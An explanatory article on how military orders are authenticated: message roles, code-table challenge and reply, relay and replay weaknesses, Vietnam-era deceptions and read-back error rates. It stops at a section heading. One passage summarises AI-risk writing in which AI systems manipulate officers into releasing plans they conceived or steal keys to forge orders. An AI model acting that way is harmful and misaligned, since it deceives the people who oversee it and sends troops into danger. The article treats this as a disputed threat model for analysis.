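# What military order authentication verifies and what it cannot

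## What an order's recipient can check, and why authorship is now in question

A military order is an instruction from a superior that a subordinate has a legal duty to carry out if it is lawful. Before acting on an order, the recipient can check that it is genuine, mainly through authentication, which confirms that the sender holds a valid secret issued by the force, such as a code table or a cryptographic key. The recipient can also repeat the order so that the sender can correct mistakes, verify a digital signature on a written message, or ask for confirmation by a second route. An enemy who passes off a false order as genuine can move a unit out of position without fighting, while a unit that ignores a genuine order because it could not check it may leave its neighbours exposed.

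### How an order travels

In the United States, the operational chain of command runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the commander of a combatant command, a headquarters in charge of all US forces in one region or for one function, and then through smaller and smaller formations. Each headquarters turns the order it receives into more specific orders for the units below it. For example, a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might order one of its battalions to take a bridge before dawn. The battalion's operations staff works out which company will go, by which road and when. The battalion commander approves the plan, and a radio operator who made none of these decisions reads the order to the company commander.

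Allied doctrine distinguishes three roles in sending a message. The standard text is ACP 121, the general communications instructions that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issue through the Combined Communications-Electronics Board (CCEB). *ACP 121 (G)*, the 2004 edition, defines the originator as the command, formation, unit or headquarters on whose authority a message is sent. The drafter is the person who composes it, and the releasing officer, or releaser, is the person who authorizes its transmission in the originator's name. The CCEB has since replaced that edition, and a letter printed in its *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016) brings edition I into force, but the three roles are standard in military messaging. A US Navy training text, *Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer*, defines them in nearly the same words and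 adds that the drafter is usually a communications officer or department head, and the releasing officer is usually the commanding officer, who may delegate the job.

The commander has the authority to release a message but not the time to write it, so the writing falls to a department head, who knows the subject but lacks that authority. A commander who writes and releases a message alone fills both roles. Under this definition, however, the originator is always an organization rather than a person, and the message is sent on its behalf, whoever in it wrote the message.

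*ACP 121 (G)* gives the releasing officer eight duties. The officer decides whether the message is necessary, checks its type and addressees, ensures that the drafter has used the right form and followed the rules for the text, sets its security classification and precedence (how urgently the system must handle it), signs or otherwise authorizes it, and forwards it for transmission. None of these duties requires finding out how the drafter arrived at the content. The same edition describes the text as "expressing the originator's thought or idea". Since the originator is a headquarters, the idea is formally attributed to the headquarters, whoever had it. That convention did no harm while only humans could draft messages, an assumption built into the definition of the drafter as a "person".

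### Six questions

The company commander who receives the order to take the bridge could ask six things about it.

1. Does the sender hold the current secret? A force issues code tables and keys to its own units and replaces them on a schedule; the time for which one stays valid is its cryptoperiod. A sender who can use today's table probably belongs to the force. An enemy who has captured the table can use it too.

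2. Did the text arrive unaltered? Static can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and a tired operator can write down the wrong map reference. An enemy with suitable equipment may be able to change a message on its way. The sender can be entirely genuine in all of these cases.

3. Is it fresh, or is it a replay? The CCEB instructs radio users to assume that adversaries intercept and analyse every transmission. An enemy who recorded last night's order to withdraw may need no code table to broadcast it again tonight.

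4. Is the sender entitled to give this order? An officer of a neighbouring battalion may hold the same code table and have no authority over this company. Under *ACP 121 (G)* originators normally address only units within their own command organization, following the chain of command, and send anything for units outside it to the appropriate senior authority, which passes it on.

5. Did an authorized person approve this text? To approve an order is to agree, as someone with the authority to do so, that this particular text go out. A clerk can send a draft too early. A staff officer can change a paragraph after the commander has read it. On a written order the signature line is the usual evidence of approval.

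6. Who conceived it? To conceive an order is to work out what it directs: the action, the target and the time. Wording the order, approving it and sending it are separate acts.

Until recently, a recipient had little reason to ask who conceived an order. Commanders have always approved plans that their staffs devised, and it makes no difference to a company commander whether the colonel or a captain on the colonel's staff chose the road to the bridge. Whoever devised the plan was a person under the same military law and could be questioned afterwards. Software can now propose plans too, and it is not a person subject to that law.

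Conceiving an order is different from wording it. A battalion commander may settle the plan, describe it to a chatbot and have the software put it into the standard format. That commander conceived the order, and the software drafted it. Another commander may ask a program for options and choose the one that sends a company over the bridge at four in the morning. That commander approved an order that the program mostly conceived. Many real cases will fall between the two, as when the commander takes the program's route but changes the hour. The company could receive the same text, word for word, in all of these cases.

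### AI in US headquarters in 2026

The United States already has much of the technology needed for the second kind of order. In December 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models. It passed one million unique users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps rather than just answering questions. Both figures appear in Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) and come from Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

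In September James Mazol, deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, again said that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. He added that about half a million of them seem to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a higher figure in its headline. The platform cannot have more users in one week than in total, so one of the two numbers is probably out of date or counts something different. By either count, more than half of the department's personnel have used it.

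User counts are weak evidence of AI's role in orders. The Pentagon introduced the platform to help with back-office work, and much of its use is surely paperwork. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such use, in which AI drafts on behalf of a human office. Two developments bring the technology closer to command. Mazol told the same September conference that the department would put the most advanced models on SIPR and JWICS, its secret and top secret networks. AI has also entered the reporting on which commanders base decisions. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team built for the White House's World Cup task force had cut the process for spot reports, which are short accounts of what someone on the ground has just seen, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according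 to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An officer who acts on such reports still conceives the order, but bases it on information that software helped to put together.

The Agent Network, which the department announced on June 25, 2026, reaches further into planning. Its partners include the three combatant commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents are to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, and the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, as MeriTalk reported. A course of action is a candidate plan that sets out who will do what, where and when, so a program that recommends one is doing most of what conceiving an order consists of. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes the planned speed and reports continuing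 concerns about the governance of such agents. A commander who receives options that fast will feel some pressure to choose among them as fast. Stanley promised that the network would go on "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Taken literally, that is a commitment about who approves a target, and it leaves open whether a person or a program proposed it.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the military network and attacks adversaries' networks, is gradually moving toward software agents that act alone. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told an Army conference on October 12 that a task force begun in April had started with agents for a handful of roles and was now mapping out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents. For each task, his staff asks whether to let the agent do it unaided or have a person check it. He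 said "all work" has a human in the loop for now. At the same event, the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, described Project Griffin, a planned system that would respond to intruders on Army networks by itself. A human operator would set the limits, and the software could choose the particular action within them. MeriTalk (2026) reported both men's remarks.

Some officers want to go further. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argued that the department should organize agents as subordinates under commanders, qualify them on real missions and let humans own the risk. Nichols reasons that a person put into a position becomes answerable for what follows but an agent does not, so the commander has to bear all the responsibility. This bears on why it matters who conceived an order. He acknowledges that his practical experience with agents comes from a hobby setup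 in his basement, so his essay is better evidence of the argument's appeal than of its feasibility. The officials quoted above described supervised work on networks and tools for recommending, drafting and reporting. None of them described software that issues orders to troops.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order gives SI the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI and leaves older documents unchanged, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Stanley's office, which leads the Agent Network, has become the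 Super Intelligence Office, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported. The same technology therefore appears as AI in statutes and earlier doctrine and as SI in newer papers. The official term does not indicate how capable a system is. In the literature on AI risk, "superintelligence" has the narrower meaning that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar in *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field.

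### The concern about unwitting obedience

Writers in that literature fear that people could come to serve an AI system's plans without knowing it. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems without bodies could still overpower humanity, in part by recruiting human allies through manipulation and deception. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann (2022), describes how people might delegate more and more decisions to AI assistants that feed them slanted information, until the assistants in effect control large organizations. In an army, either process could lead soldiers to carry out an order they believe their commander conceived when an AI system did. The system might steal a force's secrets and send the order itself, in which case no authorized person approved it and a recipient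 has at least some chance of finding that out. Or it might offer the plan to a real headquarters, where an officer reads it, finds it sensible and releases it. Both possibilities assume that future systems will pursue aims their operators do not share, which many researchers dispute. The second also assumes that the officers who review the plan will miss what is wrong with it, but it requires no forged message or stolen key.

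## Authenticating a voice order with a code table

When an order comes over an unencrypted radio net, the usual defence against forgery is a printed table of random letters that every station holds. US forces depended on such tables in Vietnam because their first portable radios could not protect speech. The National Security Agency (NSA), which supplies the US government's codes, provided printed materials instead. According to HistoryNet, operators changed call signs and frequencies on a printed schedule, replaced common military phrases with groups of random letters, and used authentication tables to tell valid stations from impostors. The Army later tried to eliminate the printed booklets that held this material, and the glossary of *TM 11-5895-1412-12&P*, an Army technical manual, lists an electronic system designed for that purpose.

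The best-known American table is DRYAD, a sheet with 25 rows labelled A to Y. Each row contains the same 25 letters in a different random order. A sheet is valid for a short cryptoperiod, often only hours. Operators can also use it to encipher short numbers such as map coordinates.

### Challenge and reply

The method works the same way on a smaller table. This invented one has five rows and uses only the letters A to E.

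| Row | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | B | E | A | C |
| B | C | B | A | E | D |
| C | E | A | D | C | B |
| D | B | D | A | E | C |
| E | A | C | E | B | D |

Suppose someone claiming to be battalion headquarters radios the company near the bridge and orders it to move at once. The company's operator doubts that the caller is really headquarters.

1. The operator picks two letters at random, B and E, and transmits "authenticate Bravo Echo".
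2. At the other end, the battalion's operator finds row B and moves along it to the letter E, which is in fourth place.
3. The reply is the letter directly below, in fourth place in row C. That letter is C, so the battalion's operator transmits "I authenticate Charlie". (For a challenge that starts in row E, the reply comes from row A.)
4. The company's operator has looked up the same two letters and checks that the answers match.

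*Radio Transmission Security*, a lesson in a US Army correspondence course, drew its material from the field manual FM 24-33, and the course's sample exchanges have the same form. In its *Authentication Table*, the correct reply to the challenge "Charlie X-ray" is "India", and the correct reply to "Delta Lima" is "Kilo".

In Army training, the called station, here the company, always challenges first. A caller who wants to prove its identity has to announce that it is ready to authenticate and wait for the called station to choose the letters. This is probably because the caller is the unknown party. If callers could challenge first, an impostor could open a conversation by demanding correct replies from genuine stations.

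Army training material allows 15 seconds for a reply, after which the operator issues a new challenge. ACP 125(G), the CCEB's 2016 radio manual, suggests 30 seconds as a reasonable limit. After a wrong answer, the operator also issues a new challenge instead of repeating the old one, and operators ignore a station that fails three times. Once a station has answered correctly, it should challenge the other station in return, unless it already knows that station to be genuine. Without that step, a battalion that had answered a company's challenge would have no proof that the company was genuine.

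The three-failure rule can lead the company to ignore a real order. An operator who is still using yesterday's sheet, or who reads the wrong row under fire, can fail three times in good faith.

### The odds of a lucky answer

With a full table of 25 letters, an impostor without a copy has a 1 in 25 chance, or 4%, of guessing correctly. If he makes three attempts, each against a new challenge, his chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (24/25)³, or 11.5%. That is high for an order that could send a company into an ambush. But his first guess exposes him 96% of the time, and the CCEB requires stations to report a suspected deception immediately by secure means.

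Two-letter replies would be much harder to guess. There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible pairs, so a blind guess would succeed 0.16% of the time, and at least one of three guesses would succeed 0.48% of the time. But two-letter replies would mean more work for the operator and slightly more time on the air. The CCEB wants individual transmissions to last no more than 20 seconds because an enemy can intercept and locate longer ones more easily.

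An enemy who has been listening has a better chance of answering correctly than one who guesses blindly. The same table allows 625 different two-letter challenges. If he has overheard 50 of them with their replies, there is an 8% chance that he knows the answer to the next random challenge. If he guesses when he doesn't know, he succeeds about 12% of the time on a single attempt. A new table returns his chance to 4%, which is one reason for short cryptoperiods. The risk from listening is also a good reason for the CCEB's instruction not to challenge stations unnecessarily, since every exchange on an open net gives a listener one more answer.

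These figures assume that operators choose their letters at random, which people do poorly. If an operator favours the same few rows or often uses his own initials, the chance of a repeat rises above 8%.

### Transmission authentication

Challenge and reply requires both stations to transmit, so it is impossible when the recipient is under radio silence. It is also slow when one headquarters must reach many units at once. In transmission authentication, the sender instead attaches a code to the message without waiting for a challenge.

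In the Army's training version, the code table has numbered columns of letter pairs. The unit assigns each station its own columns so that no two stations use the same pair. A station that needs to authenticate itself reads out its next unused pair just before the end of the transmission, for example "authentication is Hotel Foxtrot". Every station on the net then crosses that pair out.

Stations must cross out the pair after use because the sender speaks it over an open net, where an enemy can hear it. If the pair remained valid, he could attach it to an order of his own a minute later. Once everyone has crossed it out, a second use of Hotel Foxtrot is evidence of an intruder, and operators must treat it that way. The method depends on every station keeping complete records. A station that was off the air when the real message went out has not crossed out the pair, so a recording of that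 message would look new to it.

In the CCEB's version, the pair depends on the time of transmission. The sender and receiver each look up the letters for that time. In one of the CCEB's examples, a control station orders a change of frequency, gives the time as 1816 and adds "authentication is Foxtrot Romeo". A recording played back later that evening would have the wrong pair for the time, so even a station that had missed the original could detect the replay. This version requires reasonably accurate clocks instead of careful crossing out.

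### When the manuals require authentication

The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (ATP 6-02.53, 2020) requires authentication on radios that have no secure devices and lists when to authenticate. The CCEB's list for the five allied countries is similar.

| Occasion | U.S. Army, 2020 | CCEB, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that affect the tactical situation, such as moving a unit, shifting fire or changing frequency | Yes | Yes; a pre-arranged nickname can replace it for changes to the net |
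| A suspected intruder | Yes | Yes |
| Answering a challenge | Yes, but never by breaking radio silence | Yes, but never by breaking radio silence |
| First contact, or contact after a long gap | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting enemy contact | Yes, even in brevity code or operations code | Yes, if in plain language |
| Imposing or lifting radio silence | Yes, by transmission authentication | Yes, unless a codeword or nickname does the job |
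| Sending to a station under radio silence | Yes, by transmission authentication | Yes |
| Cancelling a message | Yes, if the other station cannot recognize the sender | Yes, if in plain language |
| Sending classified text unencrypted | Yes, by transmission authentication | Yes |
| Sending "in the blind", with no answer from the other station | Yes, by transmission authentication | Not listed |

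Most of the differences concern codewords. The CCEB accepts a pre-arranged codeword or nickname in place of authentication in several cases, presumably because an outsider would not know it. The Army wants authentication on contact reports even when the operator uses a code.

The order to move to the bridge falls under the first row in both lists, so authentication is mandatory whether or not the company has doubts. In one CCEB example, a control station transmits "Move now" without authentication, and the receiving station challenges it because its operator is unsure. A more trusting operator would have accepted the order without authentication. In the CCEB's second example, the sender adds a letter pair to the same two words, so authentication does not depend on the recipient having doubts.

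Units may now work from newer rules than those in the open manuals. The Army's 2020 manual replaced one from January 2016. In July 2021 ALSSA, the center that produces manuals shared by the services, issued *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Tactical Radios*, which covers the Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force. Its distribution is restricted, and ALSSA lists a worldwide review of it in July 2024. The open manuals are therefore good evidence of how the method works but weaker evidence of the exact time limits and exceptions in use today.

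### Secure nets

Under both manuals, operators stop using the code table once a net is secure. The CCEB defines a secure net as one that uses approved encryption equipment for all transmissions, and it confines authentication to nets without such equipment. A radio without the current key cannot exchange intelligible speech with the others on a secure net, so a clear voice must come from a radio that holds the key. The equipment repeats this test with every transmission, and operators do not have to remember anything, which gives encryption a large practical advantage over a paper table.

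The CCEB considers it "generally safe to assume that all stations are authentic" on a secure net, except where the enemy has captured a friendly station intact. The exception exists because the key is in the radio, which encrypts the voice of whoever presses the switch. A soldier who captures a working radio with its key loaded only has to talk, without the instruction needed to use a captured code table. The CCEB reserves authentication for non-secure nets, so its rules give an uneasy operator on a secure net no code-table test, only the general advice to watch for unfamiliar speech, odd procedure and transmissions of doubtful origin.

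The CCEB also warns that an enemy without the key can try to get around the encryption by imitating a friendly station in plain voice on a secure net, hoping that other stations will switch to plain voice to answer. Units sometimes have good reason to use plain voice, since equipment breaks and keys expire. Once they switch, they are on an open net, and the rules on code tables apply again.

### Lost tables and relayed replies

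An enemy who captures a code table can use it as well as its owners can, so forces have long treated the loss of such material as an emergency. The 84th Infantry Division's *Signal Operation Instructions* (1943), issued at Camp Howze, Texas, ordered units to report any loss, capture or compromise "by the fastest means available" and to prepare to destroy the document if capture was imminent. The instructions normally stayed in the unit's message center, and nobody was to take them out of the command post except to avoid capture. The division allowed written extracts for use elsewhere, which reduced what a captured soldier could give away.

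Reporting works only when the unit knows about the loss. The next inspection will reveal a missing sheet, but not that someone has copied a sheet and put it back. In that case the cryptoperiod limits the damage, because the copy becomes useless when the next table takes effect. The same reasoning applies to electronic keys, and the U.S. Army's 2020 manual has an appendix on restoring a radio network whose keys are compromised.

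An enemy without the table could also pass a challenge on to a genuine station and return its answer. Random challenges and crossed-out pairs mostly defeat recordings, but they don't stop this relay because the relayed reply is both correct and new. The company would have proof only that a genuine holder of the table had answered somebody, not that this holder had sent the order. A short time limit makes a relay harder, although limits of 15 or 30 seconds seem meant more to give a tired person time to search a page of letters than to prevent relays. Counter-challenges do not remove the problem, since an enemy in the middle could relay those too. Encrypting the net, or tying the reply to the content of the order, is a better remedy.

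### How often operators skipped the check

The arithmetic above assumes that somebody issues the challenge, but in Vietnam often nobody did. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a history written inside the US code agencies and originally top secret, concluded that enemy ruses on American nets often worked because US operators "usually failed to apply proper authentication procedures".

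In the most expensive example, the Viet Cong killed a guard at the Da Nang air base without anyone noticing, picked up his telephone and announced in English that the far end of the base was under attack. Nobody asked the caller to authenticate, and the guards rushed to the far end. The attackers met little resistance and did about $15 million in damage, according to the history. In another case, English speakers using the correct call signs and frequencies guided helicopters carrying troops to the wrong landing zone, which was properly marked. The crews found out when they came under fire on the approach.

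At Pleiku, the Viet Cong tapped a field telephone line, imitated a guard sergeant's Spanish accent and asked how many men were in each bunker, on the pretext of sending them hot food. The Americans recognized the deception in time. NSA (2014), which retells both base incidents, attributes this to an unspecified fault in the communication. Both incidents involved telephone calls, and guards might understandably treat a line inside their own perimeter as safe. Neither manual's list would cover these calls, because both lists concern radio.

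The Army Security Agency, which monitored the Army's own communications, listed known deception attempts against US Army units from January 1964 through July 1967. Wolfe and colleagues report that the list contained 73 incidents, of which 23 were at least partly successful. On six occasions the enemy diverted air or artillery strikes onto friendly positions, and in other cases it gained an advantage by giving false cease-fire orders. Successful deceptions led to the loss of at least eight helicopters. The Marines recorded more than 40 attempts in the first four months of 1967 alone, and the number against US forces rose several fold in 1968.

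The figure of 23 out of 73 is not a failure rate for code tables, because the list mixes cases in which operators demanded authentication with cases in which they did not. It also omits any deception that nobody noticed, and US monitors covered between 2% and 6% of American communications at best. "Usually failed" is the historians' judgment, and that passage gives no count of the orders that operators should have challenged but did not. The episodes are well supported. *NSA Releases History of American SIGINT and the Vietnam War* (Aftergood, 2008) quotes another NSA history, which records that communist forces several times called in Allied artillery or air strikes on American units over Allied radio nets. The two histories may rest on the same records, so the second may not be independent evidence.

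In a well-documented case on January 6, 1968, an intruder with what sounded like an Australian accent entered the command net of a US battalion in Tay Ninh Province, using the battalion's own call sign. He claimed to belong to an "Australian 173d Unit" and asked to coordinate operations. He did not know the authentication code, which a good accent could not replace, and gave evasive answers to challenges. He also placed himself "about 23 meters" from the battalion, which the commander, Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman, knew to be impossible. Henchman learned through other communications that there were no Australians in the province. He then kept the man talking for nearly ten hours while the battalion ran its operations on other nets, and called artillery fire on the places where the intruder might be.

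Wolfe and colleagues give several reasons why communications security in general was poor, which may help explain why operators skipped a check that takes half a minute. Operators served one-year tours, so each year units lost much of what they had taught. Many commanders doubted that the enemy could listen in, and the specialists who monitored their nets could only advise.

Some officers also thought that the rules did more harm than good. Colonel Tom Nicholson, signal officer of the 1st Cavalry Division in 1965 and 1966, recalled that the division once changed all its call signs as the rules required, then had to change them back because of the confusion. Soldiers called for medical evacuation with one call sign, "Dustoff", on a frequency that everybody knew, and he believed that this saved many lives. He knew of no case in which weak communications security had helped the enemy exploit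 US forces. He did not discuss authentication directly, but an operator who must use a code table while calling for help for wounded men faces the same need for speed.

An enemy can also sign off before anyone has time to challenge him. In a case that Army instructors used in training, a bunker switchboard received a request to light up an area where a patrol was operating, and the artillery fired the illumination. A few minutes later, a caller asked for high explosive on a target with a different number and signed off at once. On the alternate defence plan, that number referred to the same location. The switchboard could no longer challenge the caller, so it called the patrol, which had requested neither the illumination nor the high explosive.

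### The reply and the words of the order

The glossary that lists the Army's electronic replacement for paper booklets defines authentication as a measure that establishes "the validity of a transmission, message or originator". A code table does much less, because the reply doesn't depend on what the order says. In the invented table, the reply to Bravo Echo is Charlie whether the battalion has told the company to move now, stay where it is or withdraw. The challenger chooses the letters at random, and the table supplies the reply. The reply is connected to the order only because it comes shortly afterward on the same net.

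A company that mishears 0415 as 0450 will therefore still get the right letter when it challenges. Transmission authentication has the same limit. The pair shows that the sender has the table and, in the CCEB's version, that the message is current, but Lima Tango would be just as valid for any other order sent at that time. To protect the words, the code would have to depend on them, as a digital signature on a written message does. On a voice net, the company has to read the order back so the battalion can catch mistakes.

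## Reading an order back

In a read-back, the receiving station repeats the order, or its most important part, and the sending station says whether the repetition is correct. Without a read-back, the usual answer is "roger", which means only that the message arrived. A company that misheard 0415 as 0450 would answer "roger" without knowing it had the wrong time.

### The procedure on a radio net

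Under the CCEB's rules, a sender who wants a read-back says so immediately after the call signs. Suppose the battalion orders the company to move to the bridge at 0415 and the company's operator mishears the time. With the call signs omitted here, their exchange would go like this.

1. The battalion's operator transmits "Read back. Move to the bridge at zero four one five. Over."
2. The company's operator transmits "I read back. Move to the bridge at zero four five zero. Over."
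3. The battalion's operator notices the mistake and transmits "Wrong. Zero four one five. Over."
4. The company's operator repeats only the corrected part, "Zero four one five. Over."
5. The battalion's operator ends with "Correct. Out."

Neither operator needs to say "roger", because the read-back already shows that the message arrived. "Correct" also confirms to the company that the two versions match, which "roger" would not. The manual is not quite consistent about this, since an example in its opening pages ends in "roger" and the receiver has to infer that the repetition was right.

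A full read-back roughly doubles the time on the air, so the sender can ask for only one part, with "read back grid" or "read back time". When an order goes to a whole net, the sender can have one station read it back while the others listen and then confirm receipt. The sender then hears only one station's version, and the others have to notice if theirs differs. When the receiver must not reply, the operator transmits the complete message twice, with authentication, so the receiver can compare the two copies.

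In every version, the sender compares what the receiver heard with the intended message. This catches errors caused by static, a strong accent or the receiver writing something down wrong. It also gives the sender a second chance to notice his own mistakes. If the battalion's operator misreads 0415 on his message form and says 0450, the company will correctly read back 0450, and the battalion's operator may then see that it doesn't match the form. But people often miss their own mistakes when they hear them repeated. Air traffic researchers call this a type II hearback error.

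If a staff officer typed 0450 on the form by mistake, a read-back of 0450 matches the form and the operator truthfully answers "correct". An impostor could also answer "correct", so a read-back does not help prove the sender's identity.

Two more requests in the CCEB's manual involve people besides the operators. A sender adds "acknowledge" to get an answer from the addressee. The receiving operator confirms receipt, shows the message to the commanding officer or an authorized representative, and transmits "I acknowledge" only when told to. When a recipient asks the sending station to "verify" a message, the station must check with the originator, who confirms, corrects or cancels it. Of all these procedures, only "verify" could expose the staff officer's typing error, and the company would ask for it only if it suspected something was wrong.

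### How often read-backs fail

Armed forces publish little about how often read-backs go wrong. Researchers know much more about air traffic control, where controllers and pilots use read-backs all day and recorders run continuously. Most public counts of read-back errors come from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe center. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers the centers that handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covers control towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers the facilities that guide aircraft after take-off and before landing. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and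 colleagues, 2017) covers recordings from that one center in June 2016.

| Study | Recordings | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | 47 hours, 8 en route centers | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, 1994 | 48 hours, 10 towers | 8,444 | 19 (0.2%) | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | 48 hours, 8 approach facilities | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) |
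| Lennertz and colleagues, 2017 | 10 hours, 1 en route center | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

Together, these studies contain 136 wrong read-backs in 22,598 messages, or 0.6%. Controllers missed 44 of the 136, about a third, so roughly one message in 500 ended with an uncorrected error. The approach facilities account for most of that total, and the two en route figures for missed errors are based on three and two cases.

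In the 1996 study, controllers missed 16 of the 29 wrong headings that pilots read back, but only 3 of the 14 wrong altitudes. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch errors in altitudes and radio frequencies more easily because they assign the same ones over and over. They also write that people are "predisposed to hear what we expect to hear". A pilot who has just asked for one altitude may hear it in the reply even when the controller has assigned another. Similarly, a company commander who expects to move at 0450 may hear that time even when the order gives a different one.

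Longer messages led to more errors, at least en route between airports. In the 1993 study, clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. The effect was weaker in the approach study, where the error rate rose from 0.7% for one piece of information to 3.6% for five, then fell for longer messages. Cardosi and colleagues point out that a pilot who knows the airport can predict much of a long approach instruction. Few combat orders are that predictable, so the en route result is probably the better guide for a military radio net.

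These low error rates depend on counting an error only when the pilot repeated something different from what the controller said. Omissions don't count, and in 1996 pilots gave a full read-back to only 60% of messages. They seem to have improved since, as a later study of five approach facilities by Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix put the share at more than 82% by 2004. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) counted omissions too, and found that about 71% of pilots' responses were faulty in 51 hours of en route recordings from 2006. Only about 4% contained substituted or transposed content, though that is still several times the Volpe figure.

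The most pessimistic count comes from the literature review in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017), where Chen, Kopald and colleagues cite a study of approach control in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers left 92% of those errors uncorrected. They note that differences in method may explain the gap between this count and the others, because controllers often let a discrepancy pass on purpose. In one of their examples, a controller at Kennedy airport in New York told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the pilot left the turn out of the read-back. The controller didn't object, possibly because there was no other sensible way to go.

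An uncorrected read-back error rarely causes harm at an airport. Chen and colleagues estimated one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft on a runway without permission, for every 163,000 errors that controllers miss. They assumed one wrong read-back an hour on every tower frequency, around the clock, but the 1994 tower study found only 19 in 48 hours. The true risk per missed error is therefore probably more than twice their figure, but still very small. Some of these pilots had misspoken and went on to do the right thing. The controller also keeps watching the aircraft and can intervene if it turns the wrong way, whereas a battalion headquarters may not be able to see where a company goes in the dark.

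Software could listen for read-back errors that people miss, but this is hard because the errors are rare. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, calculated that an early speech-recognition system would have flagged about 10% of read-backs when only about 2% contained errors. More than 80% of its alarms would have been false, and controllers soon ignore a device like that. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a large language model to compare each instruction with its read-back, and report 91% accuracy in classifying exchanges. They tested it on partly synthetic conversations, so its false-alarm rate on live radio remains uncertain. Their abstract also links faulty read-backs to about 80% of aviation incidents, but this overstates the NASA figure behind it, which covers every kind of miscommunication,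 whether as a cause or only as a circumstance.

### Artillery and air strikes

Read-back is routine when soldiers call for artillery. In US practice, a forward observer, the soldier who can see the target, sends the request in three transmissions. The first identifies the caller and the type of mission, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target and how to engage it. The fire direction center, which computes the aim for the guns, reads back each transmission before the observer sends the next. On an unencrypted net, the center adds an authentication challenge to its last read-back, so one exchange checks both the wording and whether the other station has the code table. An observer who misses something says "say again" and never "repeat", because on an artillery net "repeat" is a request to fire the same rounds again.

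The target's location deserves the most care. The CCEB's sample read-back of a map reference uses the grid 134265, in which the first three digits give the distance east and the last three the distance north, to the nearest 100 metres. An operator who swaps two digits and writes 143265 moves the target 900 metres east, and the number still looks like a valid grid reference.

In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, and a controller, usually on the ground, briefs the pilot. The US attack brief has nine lines, which the controller normally gives three at a time.

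- Lines 1 to 3 give the starting point of the attack run, the heading and the distance to the target.
- Lines 4 to 6 give the target's elevation, description and location.
- Lines 7 to 9 cover how the controller will mark the target, where the nearest friendly troops are and how the aircraft should leave.

The pilot must read back line 4 (elevation), line 6 (location) and any restrictions, such as the headings from which the aircraft may attack. A wrong location or elevation sends the bomb to the wrong place, while a wrong description might confuse the pilot. Elevation matters because a satellite-guided bomb steers toward a point in three dimensions and approaches it at a slant. If the bomb descends at 60 degrees and the elevation is off by 100 feet, it will land about 58 feet long or short on flat ground.

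The required lines have varied between forces and over time. An older NATO version in the Marine Corps manual *Close Air Support* had ten mandatory items, lettered A to J, and the pilot had to read back only A, D and H. For the US brief, the revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3* that followed the July 2009 edition set out when controllers may shorten lines 1 to 3 and added procedures for several targets to line 6.

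For an attack on coordinates, US doctrine also has the crew read the elevation and location from the aircraft's system or the weapon rather than from the pilot's notes. The controller speaks the numbers, the pilot writes them down, someone types them into the aircraft's computer, and the computer passes them to the weapon. A read-back from the weapon checks all of these steps, but one from the notes checks only that the pilot wrote the numbers down correctly. If the pilot then mistyped the location, the controller would still hear the right numbers and approve an attack on the wrong place.

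An example from air traffic control shows why this is worth the extra seconds. In the 1996 recordings, a pilot repeated a new radio frequency correctly but then dialled it wrong, and the mistake became apparent only when he called back to ask for the frequency again.

### The strike near Kandahar

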